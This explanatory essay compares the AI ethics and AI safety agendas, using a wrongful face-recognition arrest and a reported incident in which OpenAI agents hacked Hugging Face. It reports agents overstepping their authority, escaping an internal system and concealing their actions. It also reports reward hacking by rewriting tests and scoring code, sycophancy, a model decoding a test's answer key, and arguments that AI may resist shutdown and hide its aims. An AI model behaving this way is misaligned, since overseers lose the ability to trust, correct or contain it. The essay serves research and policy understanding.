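# Catastrophic risks from frontier AI and broader AI harms: how the two agendas relate

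## The two agendas and the terms they use

People who work on the dangers of artificial intelligence (AI) pursue two agendas. One is to prevent catastrophes, including human extinction, that the most capable systems might cause or help to cause. The other is to reduce harms from systems that companies and governments already use, such as discrimination, surveillance, abusive imagery and job losses. The agendas share some causes, methods and supporters, but their advocates have argued publicly over which deserves attention. They disagree partly about terms, which two recent cases help to define.

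### Two cases

In August 2024 a man tried to cash a check at a bank in Florence, Kentucky, with a forged Texas driver's license. The teller refused, and the bank's cameras recorded a clear image of his face. According to Diario Judicial's *Que el algoritmo no te mande en cana*, a legal news report, a police detective ran a still from the footage through face-recognition software. The software linked it to a police photograph of Alain Vizcay Osorio and to a Facebook profile under a different name. Osorio lived in Nebraska. Officers arrested him in Florida in January 2025, and he spent about two weeks in custody before he made bail. Prosecutors dropped the charges that May, after he showed that he was at work in Nebraska when the man presented the check.

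Osorio is suing the detective, who denies wrongdoing. In November 2026 a federal judge let the suit proceed, ruling that the Constitution forbids an arrest based solely on an uncorroborated conclusion by AI, according to ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026). Osorio's complaint cites the police department's own policy, which treats a face match as only a lead that cannot establish identity by itself. Angela Lipps, a Tennessee woman, spent six months in jail on a North Dakota theft charge after another false match. The city of Fargo concedes that the arrest may have been wrong but denies breaking the law, according to Biometric Update's *Police deny legal wrongdoing in arrest prompted by false facial recognition match*.

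The other case involved AI agents, systems that carry out long, multi-step tasks with little supervision. In July 2026, agents at OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, spent several days hacking Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Nobody had told them to break in, and they coordinated the attack on a message board that OpenAI had not approved, according to *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by METR, an outside evaluator.

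Face-recognition software does one job, whereas OpenAI's agents ran on *frontier AI*, which means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time and the systems built on them.

The harms differ too. Osorio's two weeks in custody are an example of *broader AI harms*, which fall short of catastrophe and are mostly already occurring. *Catastrophic risk* is the chance that AI contributes to harm on the scale of mass death or the breakdown of essential systems (some legislators have set numerical thresholds). *Existential risk* is the extreme case, the chance of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. Some researchers use "existential" more broadly, for a threat to the existence of a particular person or community. The hack of Hugging Face was far from a catastrophe by any of these definitions, but it matters to people who worry about catastrophe because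 of how it happened.

Three more terms describe how things go wrong. *Misuse* is people deliberately using AI to do harm, as when a criminal has a model write the code for a cyberattack. *Misalignment* is an AI system pursuing something other than what its developers or users intend. *Loss of control* means that people can no longer correct or stop an AI system. The hack was misalignment, since OpenAI did not intend it, but it was not loss of control, since it ended after some days. Osorio's arrest fits none of the three terms well. By his account, a detective trusted a tool too much and skipped checks that the police department required. Many of the broader harms similarly occur when an institution acts on an AI system's error. People developed this vocabulary with powerful autonomous systems in mind, and it has no good word for such cases.

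### Present and future, limited and catastrophic

Writers on the subject often sort the two agendas by time, into "near-term" and "long-term" concerns. This runs two distinctions together. One is whether the danger comes from systems that exist now or from systems that nobody has built yet. The other is how much harm is at stake, limited or catastrophic. Any combination is possible:

- **Present and limited.** Police jail a man because of a false face match.
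- **Present and catastrophic.** A chatbot already on the market gives a would-be terrorist useful help towards a biological weapon. The mass death is only a chance, but people are exposed to that chance today.
- **Future and limited.** An employer in 2032 installs a new hiring system that unfairly turns down disabled applicants.
- **Future and catastrophic.** A system more capable than any person pursues goals of its own, and nobody can shut it down.

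When people use timing as a proxy for scale, they overlook the middle two cases. Wanting to "deal with the harms of today" is not a reason to ignore the chatbot, and wanting to prepare for future systems is not a reason to ignore the employer.

The labels "near-term" and "long-term" are also misleading, and Häggström (2024), in *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety*, proposes dropping them. He points out that as late as 2020, the most ambitious forecast of when AI would transform civilisation, by the researcher Ajeya Cotra, had a median three decades away. By 2024 many estimates had shrunk to less than ten years, so calling the event "long-term" invites confusion. Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2024), in *Views on AI aren't binary*, observe that bias and inequality will persist for the foreseeable future, so "near-term" does not describe them. They add that "near-term"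 can make people who work on bias sound short-sighted, and "long-term" can flatter those who apply it to themselves.

### Where the two fields came from

*AI ethics* is the research and advocacy that grew up around fairness, accountability and the social effects of deployed systems. According to Bristow and colleagues, its sources include work on algorithmic bias, machine ethics, critical theory, and science and technology studies (the study of how technology and society shape each other). An early landmark, *Gender Shades* (2018) by Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru, showed that commercial software for classifying faces by gender was much less accurate for some groups than for others. It appeared in the proceedings of the first Conference on Fairness, Accountability and Transparency, whose name people still use as shorthand for the whole community. Worry about wrongful arrests like those of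 Osorio and Lipps comes directly from this work.

*AI safety* is research and advocacy aimed at making AI reliable and controllable, much of it concerned with future, more capable systems. It has roots in mid-twentieth-century problems in control theory, but the present community formed largely around existential risk. Many of its members came to it through effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with available resources, or longtermism, the view that people in the far future matter morally as much as people alive now.

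Häggström recommends Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) as the classic statement of the worry. The reasoning is roughly as follows. It is possible, perhaps quite soon, to build a machine far better than humans at whatever it takes to gain power. A very capable system could have almost any final goal, so high intelligence does not guarantee humane goals. Whatever its final goal, the system will pursue it more successfully if it stays switched on and gathers resources, so it has a reason to resist being shut down. It may also have a reason to hide its aims until resistance would succeed. On this argument, misalignment in a sufficiently capable system leads to loss of control.

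The field had a more practical side almost from the start. In 2016 Dario Amodei and colleagues published *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, which set much of the early technical agenda. They defined their subject as unintended and harmful behaviour arising from the poor design of real-world AI systems, without mentioning catastrophe. So the term "AI safety" had two rather different meanings before people argued over it in public.

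### The dispute of 2023

In November 2022 Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist then spending a year at OpenAI, said in a talk that until recently he had thought "AI ethics" and "AI safety" meant more or less the same thing. He had since learned that the two communities "despise each other". Häggström quotes the remark and calls it overly pointed, but sees more truth in it than he would like. Researchers had already published a proposal for bridging the divide in 2019, and the open letters of 2023 brought the tension to a much larger public.

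In March 2023, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, published an open letter calling on all AI laboratories to stop training anything more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, citing potentially catastrophic effects on society. OpenAI had recently released GPT-4, its best model at the time. More than 30,000 people signed the letter. The most prominent objection came from researchers who were also working to reduce the social risks of AI. They replied that the signatories were giving speculative risks too much attention and disregarding harms the AI industry was already causing.

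On 30 May the Center for AI Safety, another non-profit, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the two most-cited computer scientists, signed it, as did the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Critics could now argue that executives were warning the world about a technology they were racing to build, and some commentators suspected that the executives wanted publicity or friendly regulation. Gebru objected to hearing about the risk from the "same people who have poured billions of dollars into these companies". Dan Hendrycks, who ran the Center for AI Safety, listed systemic bias and misinformation among the important and urgent risks and said that societies could manage several risks at once.

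In June, the *Nature* editorial "Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today" argued, among other things, that talk of doomsday let a homogeneous group of executives and technologists dominate the discussion of AI risks and regulation.

Häggström set out to describe a symmetrical feud but found that calls for the other side to leave the limelight came overwhelmingly from AI ethics. From the safety side he found little more than occasional snide remarks and comparisons of the two kinds of risk. Hinton, for example, said that being replaced by more intelligent machines was a more serious threat than bias, but that bias also needed urgent attention. Häggström says his sympathies are mostly with the safety side, which is a reason for some caution, though anyone can check the texts he cites. People in AI ethics may resent being dismissed as much as people in AI safety resent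 being told to be quiet. Bristow and colleagues record that safety advocates had dismissed ethics concerns as "pet issues" or as arguments about status, and that some researchers had suffered professionally for raising them, often at companies that now invest heavily in the safety agenda.

### What should count as AI safety

The dispute is partly about what the term "AI safety" means. In *What Is AI Safety?*, Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) defend a broad definition, the Safety Conception, under which a research project belongs to AI safety if and only if it aims to prevent or reduce harms from the development and deployment of AI systems. Work on bias or surveillance then counts as much as work on rogue AI. They contrast this with the Catastrophic Conception, under which the field is exclusively or primarily about catastrophic risks from future systems.

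They think most researchers would accept the broad definition if asked. Amodei and colleagues wrote something close to it in 2016, and the US AI Safety Institute later did too. But people do not always apply a concept as they define it, and the authors find the narrow reading in many places. The stated reason for the AI Alignment Forum, a website where safety researchers discuss their work, is the danger that powerful misaligned AI may pose to civilisation. Another influential paper defines safety research in machine learning by its emphasis on "long-term and long-tail risks".

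Their first argument against the narrow reading is that it separates problems that belong together. Most technical safety work consists of experiments on existing models, and its central questions, such as how to make a model robust to attack or understand its internal workings, are not specific to catastrophe. A language model produces hate speech for the same reason it produces bomb-making instructions, which is the text its developers trained it on. Some catastrophes would also be larger versions of harms that others already study. If AI undermined democratic institutions and a population permanently lost its political power, that would be an extreme result of processes familiar to misinformation researchers.

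They also argue that the narrow reading does practical damage, in three ways.

The first problem with reading "AI safety" narrowly, as work on future catastrophe, is gatekeeping. If two teams run nearly the same experiments on a current model, only the team that connects its results to future catastrophe counts as doing AI safety. The researchers who draw that connection will mostly be those who already accepted the narrow reading.

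The second is lost expertise. Governments that consult "AI safety experts" will leave out people who know how AI harms society now, even though they may also have useful things to say about catastrophe.

The third is cover for companies, or "safety-washing". A developer can say it is deeply committed to safety, but mean the safety of systems that do not exist, while it resists rules on the products it sells.

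All three are plausible, but Harding and Kirk-Giannini reach them by comparing imagined research communities, each organised around a different definition. They have no measurements of how much harm a broad or narrow field prevents.

The best reason for the narrow reading is focus. In a field that covers every harm from AI, the danger with the largest stakes could become one item on a long list. That danger is easy to neglect because the victims of a future catastrophe cannot sue anyone or lobby for research, whereas Osorio could go to court and name the detective. Harding and Kirk-Giannini anticipate the objection that catastrophe would lose priority in a broad field. They reply that it would lose only its *automatic* priority, because a broad field will still favour work on catastrophe if that work prevents more harm than other work. Otherwise, they argue, it should not come first. They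 suspect that work on catastrophe does not prevent more harm than other work.

That reply depends on the contest being fair, and another of their own arguments casts doubt on this. They stress that work on existing systems is much easier to do and to assess. If so, a contest on the merits will tend to favour projects with visible results, even where a less testable project matters more. Reserving a place for catastrophe research is one way to correct for that bias.

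The two positions can be partly reconciled. Medicine has specialists in rare and deadly diseases, and other doctors are still seen as practising medicine. The case against the narrow reading is strongest when a specialty claims the name of the whole field and the role in policymaking that comes with it. It is weaker when the specialty has its own name, although Harding and Kirk-Giannini mean it to apply there too. The broad definition would not absorb AI ethics either. By Harding and Kirk-Giannini's own account, even the widest reading of AI safety leaves out questions of who holds power, whether they use it legitimately and what justice is due to people AI has already harmed, because these are largely not questions about preventing harm.

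Bristow and colleagues argue that reserving the word "safety" for extinction risk implies that biased policing is not a safety matter for the people police arrest.

### More than two camps

The same three authors think the picture of two hostile camps is a caricature, and they wrote their paper partly to talk readers out of it. In the stereotype, one side cares only about social harms, attributes them to social causes and regards the excitement about AI as hype. The other cares only about extinction, sees it as a technical problem and believes the excitement is justified. In practice, people disagree about whether AI will soon do most paid work, whether open release of powerful models is dangerous, whether AI companies hold too much power and whether those companies profit from talk of extinction, and a person's answer to one of these questions does not settle their answers to the others.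 Many participants belong to neither camp, including security professionals, open-source developers, libertarians and the accelerationists who want AI to advance as fast as possible.

The two supposedly opposed groups also agree on a good deal. Both doubt that technology companies take their responsibilities seriously, worry about competitive pressure and weak accountability, want robust regulation, and back many of the same proposals. Bristow and colleagues fear that the stereotype of opposing camps could become self-fulfilling. Political scientists have found that when people sort themselves into exclusive groups, conflict escalates more easily and fewer people speak up for intermediate positions. One remedy Bristow and colleagues propose is for people to say publicly when they agree with the other side or disagree with their own.

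It is unclear how much of the caricature is false. The account of the two sides' grievances relies heavily on press articles, blogs and social media posts, and was written without knowledge of any comprehensive map of opinion. It establishes that many people fit neither stereotype, but not how many.

They also suggest that the deepest difference is over how likely AI agents are to escape human control. People near the safety pole expect continued progress to make such agents possible eventually, while people near the ethics pole have tended to think this outcome negligibly likely, if not impossible, for the foreseeable future. The hack of Hugging Face makes the strongest form of the second position harder to defend, though agents that got past their restrictions for a few days are still far from agents that nobody can stop.

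The two groups also tend to weigh harms differently. The safety agenda leans towards counting everybody's interests equally, including those of future generations, and so towards the greatest total benefit. The ethics agenda leans towards giving priority to those who already bear the heaviest burdens. Two people could therefore accept the same probability of catastrophe and still disagree about whether to spend next year's budget on preventing it or on helping people in Osorio's position.

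## What AI ethics methods can and cannot do about frontier risks

A method built for one agenda helps the other only where the harms share causes. If a chatbot flatters users for the same reason that an agent escapes human control, one fix may work for both. Otherwise, a method that works well against discrimination may do nothing to reduce the risk from biological weapons.

### How one kind of training produces both failures

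Developers cannot directly measure most of what they want from a model. They want sound advice and working software, so they measure things that usually go along with these, such as whether users approve of an answer or whether code passes automated checks. Training then makes whatever scores well more common. When a model scores well by doing something nobody intended, researchers call it *reward hacking* or *specification gaming*. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026) follows the pattern from simple video games to the hack of Hugging Face. Rogero wrote it for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned of extinction from AI, but most of the cases come from other laboratories and evaluators.

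In a training stage called reinforcement learning, a chatbot writes answers to a prompt, a scoring system rates them, and developers adjust the chatbot so that highly rated answers become more likely. Part of the score often comes from a *reward model*, a second model trained on people's choices between pairs of answers. Suppose a distressed user writes that all her colleagues are plotting against her. One answer agrees, and another gently asks what makes her think so. Some raters will prefer the first because it feels more supportive, whether or not they believe the story. The reward model then learns to score agreement highly, and the next round of training makes the chatbot more agreeable. Researchers call this tendency to endorse a user's mistaken beliefs *sycophancy*.

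In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) calculate how much reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) shifts a model's answers in an idealised case. After training, the probability of each answer is proportional to its original probability multiplied by e^(βr), where r is the answer's score and β is how hard the developer optimises. If a chatbot originally agrees with a false belief 30% of the time, and agreeing answers score 1 while correcting answers score 0, agreement rises to 54% with β = 1 and 90% with β = 3. The same formula would make agreement rarer if correcting answers scored higher, so training amplifies a preference that is already in the scores.

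One study tested how often reward models favour flattery. It added a user's mistaken suggestion to quiz questions, generated 64 replies to each that agreed with the mistake and 64 that corrected it, and had public reward models score them. The agreeing replies scored higher on average for roughly 30–40% of the prompts. Picking the highest-scoring of many replies made flattery more common on those prompts and less common on the rest.

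OpenAI ran into the problem with real users in April 2025, when it updated GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT, using an extra training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI explained in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that this and other changes had probably weakened the main signal, which had been limiting flattery. The new version validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse, and OpenAI began withdrawing it after three days. The checks before launch had mostly looked good, and a small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI followed the users' response. The trial had the same flaw as the training, since both relied on users' approval.

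The formula applies to cheating as well as flattery. Suppose a coding agent solves a problem honestly in 20% of attempts, fails in 78%, and in 2% writes code that tricks the automated checks. An attempt scores 1 if it passes the checks, honestly or not, and 0 if it fails. With β = 3, honest solutions rise to 77% of attempts and cheating rises to 8%, about four times its starting rate. If the problem is too hard for the agent to solve honestly, so that 2% of attempts cheat and the rest fail, cheating rises to 29%. This fits a finding Rogero reports, that models which behave well on standard tasks may start to cheat on harder versions.

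*Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) tests the effect of this training directly. It uses eight tasks in which a model could score well by doing something unintended. For example, a sales agent short of its quota could log invalid sales, and a data-entry agent could make up a summary of an article missing from its files. The paper compares four models before and after reinforcement learning. All four gamed the tasks more often afterward, with increases of 32% to 170%. Some of the increase may reflect greater skill rather than a greater inclination to cheat, because the earlier models sometimes could not get far enough in a task to cheat.

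Agents from leading companies do the same when tested on software work. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) describes models that changed the tests or the scoring code, often successfully. On one METR task that Rogero cites, a model gamed the score in 80% of attempts, and in 95% when the prompt told it to use only methods the task's designer likely intended. The agents that broke into Hugging Face were apparently trying to cheat on tests too.

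A flattering chatbot is an alignment failure in the ordinary sense, because training produced sycophancy even though OpenAI's published account of how its models should behave explicitly discourages it. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues count sycophancy as a form of specification gaming, and the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) classes it as a major type of reward hacking.

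Harms with a common cause may not have a common fix, however. Rogero cites experiments in which Anthropic's researchers found that models that learned to game their tasks also became much more likely to deceive people and sabotage safety research. Training on human feedback removed this behaviour from casual chats but not from more complex tasks. A developer could therefore see no problems in chat conversations and still have a dangerous agent.

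### Other causes the agendas share

*Opacity* makes both kinds of failure harder to find, because nobody can easily read a neural network's reasons off its internal numbers. Rogero describes a 2018 study by John Zech and colleagues of a model meant to detect pneumonia in chest scans. The model had learned to recognise scans from hospitals where pneumonia was common, and it did much worse on unfamiliar scans. A patient with a wrong diagnosis could not have found that out. Similarly, a developer whose agent behaves well cannot easily tell whether its reasons for doing so will last. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, find that both fields study opacity, but ethics researchers look at whether an explanation helps people who are subject to an automated decision, while safety researchers want to use it to monitor and control the model.

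*Competition* gives developers a reason to skip checks. A company that delays a product to test it bears the expense of the delay, while much of the harm from an untested product falls on other people. This applies to sellers of hiring software and frontier laboratories alike. It is harder to show that competition changed a particular decision. OpenAI launched the flattering update despite its testers' doubts. Rogero reports that in July 2026, after discovering that its agents had gained control of an internal software system, OpenAI fixed the flaws they had exploited and continued training. Days later, the agents found another way to use the system and then broke out onto the internet. One would expect both decisions from a company under competitive pressure, but nobody has shown that competition caused them.

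*Concentrated power* means that the people who choose what to measure and hold the records are seldom the people who get hurt. A rejected job applicant usually cannot inspect the hiring system. Even professional evaluators depend on the companies' goodwill. METR got access to internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), but any of the four could have withdrawn silently before approving the release of its non-public information. METR also admits that it left out some unflattering claims when it could not solidly defend them and they mattered little to its conclusions.

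### Causes special to frontier systems

Some of the causes behind frontier risks have no close counterpart in hiring software or face recognition.

One frontier risk is that a model could help someone use weapons that kill on a mass scale. Discrimination usually adds up over many ordinary decisions, whereas a single useful answer to the wrong person could contribute to a catastrophe, however well the model treats everyone else. That person is also trying to get past the safeguards. Developers respond with *capability evaluations*, which test whether a model can do something dangerous. OpenAI, for example, checks models that may be at the frontier for the ability to cause severe harm through cyberattacks or biological weapons.

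Another is that agents can act for a long time without supervision. Osorio's arrest went through a detective and other officers, any of whom could have stopped to check. An agent may take thousands of steps with nobody in a position to do so. According to Rogero, the OpenAI agents that took over the internal system had been exploiting it for more than two months, at first to pass messages to one another, and the company found out only when the system crashed.

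Frontier models may also behave differently when someone is testing them. Rogero reports that Anthropic found in March 2026 that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had sometimes identified which published test it was taking, then found the answer key online and decoded it. The company documented two successful attempts and sixteen failed ones. Face-recognition software cannot do this, although its seller might cheat on a test. The US standards agency, NIST, now advises that an evaluation's tasks and scoring must resist gaming or subversion by the models being evaluated.

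### Fairness audits

An *audit* is a structured check of a system, its records or its developer against a stated standard. In a fairness audit, the auditor starts with a system's decisions, the correct outcomes where they are known, and each person's group. The auditor then compares the groups, usually by how often the system selects their members or makes errors about them. This method can detect a gap between a stand-in and the real goal when the gap hurts one group more than another.

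An audit can also miss that a tool does not work. Raji, Kumar and colleagues (2022) observe in *The Fallacy of AI Functionality* that audits of hiring tools mostly check the "four-fifths rule", under which a protected group's selection rate should be at least 80% of the rate for the group selected most often. The audits rarely check whether the tool can predict who will do the job well, so a tool that picked applicants at random would normally pass.

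AI ethics methods are hard to apply to frontier systems partly for statistical reasons. Suppose an audit tests face-recognition software on two groups of 1,000 innocent people, and the software wrongly flags 50 people (5%) in one group and 80 (8%) in the other. The 95% confidence interval for the true difference is about 0.8 to 5.2 percentage points, so the auditor can conclude that the software treats the groups differently. With error rates around 5%, an audit of this size would struggle to detect a difference of less than about two points, but the errors are common enough to count.

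If an evaluator runs an AI agent 10,000 times and sees no dangerous failures, they can say with 95% confidence that it fails in no more than about 3 runs in 10,000. The chance of seeing no failures is (1 − p)^10,000, where p is the true failure rate, and that chance falls to 5% when p is about 0.0003. If customers run the agent 10 million times a day, a failure rate at that upper limit would mean 3,000 failures a day. The test cannot distinguish this from zero failures a day. Lowering the limit to one failure a day would take about 30 million runs without a failure.

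Even this weak assurance assumes that the test runs resemble real use. A random sample of customers does not represent an attacker who tries one trick after another. The assurance also assumes that the agent behaves the same way in the test as outside it. Suppose the agent recognises nine tests out of ten and always behaves well when it does. Then only 1,000 of the runs provide evidence about real use, and the limit rises to 3 in 1,000, or 30,000 failures a day. If it recognises every test, a clean record puts no limit on the failure rate in real use. The evaluator cannot tell from the 10,000 clean runs how many tests the agent recognised.

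Auditing in the wider sense can be applied to frontier risks. An outsider can check whether a developer kept its records, ran the tests it promised and acted on the results. These checks don't require catching a rare failure in a sample. Group comparisons also have some use. For instance, an auditor could check whether a model's safeguards against weapons requests fail more often in some languages than in others.

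### Model cards and other documentation

A *model card* is a short public document in which a developer reports a model's test results, intended uses and known limitations, so that buyers, regulators and researchers can compare it with other models. Model cards came out of AI ethics, as did datasheets, which do the same for the data behind a model. Frontier AI companies have adopted the idea and describe their safety tests for major launches in longer documents called system cards. Documentation gives outsiders information that the developer already has, but it does little to uncover facts the developer doesn't know.

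A model card is limited to what the developer thought to measure and was willing to publish. OpenAI's release process had no test for sycophancy when it released the flattering GPT-4o update, so even a careful card would have had no result to report. OpenAI also concedes that its release notes said too little about the changes it had made. If a model behaves differently when tested, its card may also accurately report results that do not hold in real use.

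Documents also need readers who act on them. By Osorio's account, the detective ignored the police department's written policy on face matches.

### Participation by affected people

Participatory methods involve people who live with a system's effects. Their experience and judgement of what matters should lead the developer to change the requirements or decide not to build the system. These methods address the choice of stand-in more directly than the other three do. For example, a claimant can tell an agency that speed is the wrong thing to measure if fast decisions are often wrong. Participation also moves some power away from developers if they have to listen.

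Counting users' reactions is a much more limited form of participation. In OpenAI's trial, users' approval helped lead to the launch of the flattering model. A user who had acted on its advice might have judged it differently in an interview a week later.

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh find participatory methods almost entirely absent from the AI safety literature. For *Studying People to Study AI* (2026), Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues surveyed 93 researchers in safety and ethics and interviewed 17. The researchers broadly agreed that studies of real people produce valuable evidence, but said they carry out few because they lack time, funding and access to participants. Those in technical fields tended to value such studies less. The interviewees were probably more enthusiastic about them than their colleagues, since most had some experience of such research. Bo and colleagues also warn against "human-washing",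 in which researchers include people for show.

Explainable AI is a good example of what technical researchers can miss. Researchers built tools on the assumption that explanations would help people work with AI, but studies of actual users showed that explanations could lead people to rely on the AI too much and make worse decisions.

Participatory methods have gaps when applied to frontier risks. Nobody has lived through an AI-assisted pandemic, so there is no group with experience to consult. Everyone would be affected, which makes it hard to decide whom to include. Organisers cannot share the details of a dangerous capability with a public panel. Participants can say how much risk they would accept, and in return for what, but they cannot tell whether an AI agent will behave differently when it is not being monitored.

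### Liability and recourse

*Recourse* is a way for a person to challenge or reverse a decision about them. *Liability* is the legal duty to pay for harm. Both start with an injured person, a record of what happened and a rule that somebody broke. When they work, they lead to a correction or compensation and give the next developer a reason to be more careful. Liability can therefore counter competitive pressure to skip checks, because a company that skips them may have to pay for the harm that results.

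Recourse is slow even when the harm is clear. Michigan's automated system MIDAS falsely flagged more than 20,000 people for unemployment benefit fraud. Raji and colleagues describe one of them, Brian Russell, who had to file for bankruptcy. The state took two years to clear him.

Recourse comes too late for a catastrophe, because the people killed cannot appeal and no company could pay for the damage of a pandemic. Liability therefore deters a developer less from the largest harms than from harms it could pay for. Responsibility is also hard to prove if the damage involved a model, a criminal who used it and a laboratory that sold the materials. Liability works better on the smaller incidents that may come before a catastrophe. If an agent breaks into another company's computers, there is an identifiable victim with losses, and making the agent's developer pay for them gives it a reason to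 contain the next agent. This depends on victims finding out what happened, and they may need the developer's logs to do so.

### Where alignment work does not help

Alignment research tries to make AI systems do what people intend. When the buyer of a system intends the harm, successful alignment does not help the victim and can make the harm worse.

If a government uses face recognition to follow its critics through a city, making the software more accurate and reliable makes the surveillance more effective. Similarly, an agency that wants to spend less on home care may buy a system that cuts people's hours, and the system may have no bugs and produce the savings the agency ordered. Raji and colleagues list Tammy Dobbs, who lost critical healthcare benefits, among the victims of AI that does not work, but an agency that only wanted lower costs might call the same outcome a success. A claimant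 in that position needs a law that sets a minimum level of care and a tribunal that can enforce it.

One reply is that alignment should mean alignment with human values, not just with a customer's wishes. Researchers at Anthropic already treat some obedience as an alignment problem, and reported it as one when frontier models helped users commit fraud in simulated workplaces. A developer can train a general-purpose model to refuse such requests, which protects third parties whenever a buyer depends on that model.

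The protection has limits. Fraud is a crime almost everywhere, but cutting someone's care hours may be legal, and people disagree about whether it is wrong. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) argues that no technique can settle which values a system should follow, because human values vary between groups, change over time and may shift under the influence of AI. A company that settles the question by choosing what its model will refuse makes a political decision on everyone's behalf and adds to the concentration of power that proponents of both agendas worry about. A buyer who meets a refusal can also switch to simpler software, since cutting benefits or matching faces does not require a frontier model.

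### What safety researchers already study

Safety research may address everyday problems more than its reputation suggests. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025) examined this in *AI Safety for Everyone*. They searched two large databases of scholarly work for papers that combined a term for AI, a word beginning "safe", "robust" or "align", and terms for stages in a system's life such as design, training or deployment. The search ended on 1 November 2023 with 2,666 papers, and they added 117 by following citations from 11 influential works.

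The reviewers then screened titles and abstracts, followed by full texts, and excluded papers that were not mainly about AI, were not clearly motivated by a need for safe AI, or applied only to one narrow domain. They sorted the remaining 383 papers into eight groups by the kind of risk each addressed. The largest group dealt with noise and outliers, such as classifiers that fail on corrupted images or mislabelled data. The next largest dealt with a lack of monitoring, which covers opaque models and privacy violations. The smallest, on undesirable behaviour, included theoretical work on agents that resist correction and a few papers on containing superintelligence. Kasirzadeh (2025) adds in *From Doomsday to Due Diligence*, an essay about the review, that only a very small fraction of the papers explicitly addressed extinction and that roughly two-thirds proposed or tested practical fixes.

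These results depend heavily on which papers were selected. The word "robust" brings in much ordinary machine learning research by people who may never have thought of themselves as safety researchers. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh acknowledge that their review leaves out most unpublished papers and the online forums where researchers worried about catastrophe do much of their writing. The review shows that peer-reviewed research on making AI safe is mostly about practical engineering, but it does not show what the people who call themselves the AI safety community work on.

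"Everyday" also has a particular meaning here. A classifier that handles blurry images better might have spared Osorio a false match, but it could not have got him out of jail once he was there. In a later comparison of 3,555 papers, including preprints from safety laboratories, the same researchers found that racial disparity and the lack of recourse were concerns almost only in ethics papers.

### What ethics guidelines leave out

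Safety researchers can make the opposite complaint, that AI ethics rarely addresses highly capable systems. The usual evidence is Hagendorff's *The Ethics of AI Ethics* (2019), which compared 22 major, then-recent guidelines that were not limited to one narrow aspect of AI ethics. None of them discussed existential threats or a malevolent artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system with abilities as broad as a person's. Hagendorff called this the most striking aspect of his findings, because writers such as Bostrom had already discussed the danger at length.

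According to the *State of AI Ethics Report (Volume 6, February 2022)*, privacy and fairness each appeared in 82% of the guidelines. Accountability appeared in 77%, safety and cybersecurity in 73%, and human oversight, control or auditing in 54%.

Lists of risks show a similar gap. *The AI risk repository* (2024), a database of risks drawn from 74 documents, records what type of AI each document was about. Four were about AGI, thirteen were about large language models, and 27, the largest group, did not define the type of AI.

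These counts are good evidence about the documents but weaker evidence about the field today. The guidelines Hagendorff reviewed date from before ChatGPT. Such reviews also tend to select documents by their labels. For example, a larger 2019 survey by Jobin, Ienca and Vayena looked for documents from around the world that were labelled as principles or guidelines. A search like that could miss a company's plan for handling catastrophic risks.

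The more serious reply is that a good rule need not mention superintelligence. A rule that someone must be responsible for what an AI system does applies to a frontier agent as much as to a hiring tool. On this view, the 27 documents that never defined AI are not at fault, because their principles apply to any system. The duties to keep records, submit to outside checks and compensate victims all made sense after the break-in at Hugging Face, and none of them required a new ethics.

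That is right about who is responsible but less convincing about what that person should do. A principle of human oversight assumes that a human can see what the system is doing and stop it, but OpenAI's staff failed to notice for two months. Hagendorff found only one guideline with notes on technical application, and those were few.

Kasirzadeh responds to a related objection, that fixes for today's systems will not scale to far more capable ones. She points out that aircraft inspection grew from crude beginnings into strict rules through decades of learning from failures. The analogy holds for harms that society can survive and study, but not for an accident that nobody gets to learn from, which is the kind that most worries researchers focused on catastrophic risk. Her proposal for a confidential database of near misses, modelled on aviation's, is a partial answer, because investigators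 can learn something from an AI agent that escapes for a week and is caught.

### Whether the systems work at all

Raji and colleagues raised a deeper objection to the safety agenda in 2022, arguing that people on all sides of the debate wrongly assume AI products work. They picked out 283 cases between 2012 and 2021 from a public database of more than 800 AI controversies. In each case, a failure of the technology itself caused the reported harm. Some systems attempted the impossible, such as inferring criminality from a face. Others had design faults, broke down in use or never did what the seller claimed. Raji and colleagues say critics who warn of AI's superhuman powers can end up repeating the industry's marketing.

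They apply this to loss of control. They write that the fear of an agent escaping human control assumes the industry can get AI to carry out any clearly stated objective, so that the only hard part is choosing the right one. In their view, AI has to work at all before there can be a danger that it "will work too well".

This was a reasonable reading of the evidence in 2022, but by 2026 its premise about capability no longer holds. METR's list *Documented AI Agent Incidents* has so far recorded 44 cases in which agents took steps clearly against their users' intentions. In 25 of them, the agent both went beyond its authority and took steps to conceal something. Because the list covers only known cases, it cannot show how common such behaviour is. METR also studied internal agents at the four large developers and concluded that in February and March 2026 these agents plausibly had the means,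 motive and opportunity to start small "rogue deployments", groups of agents running without human knowledge or permission. The agents could not have made these deployments hard to shut down, but METR expected that to change substantially within months.

The argument also had a flaw that did not depend on the date, which is that it treats working and failing as opposites. An agent that reward hacks by rewriting its own tests fails at the job its developers wanted done but succeeds, sometimes with great skill, at raising its score. Loss of control requires highly capable systems that developers cannot reliably direct, not developers who can make AI carry out any objective they state.

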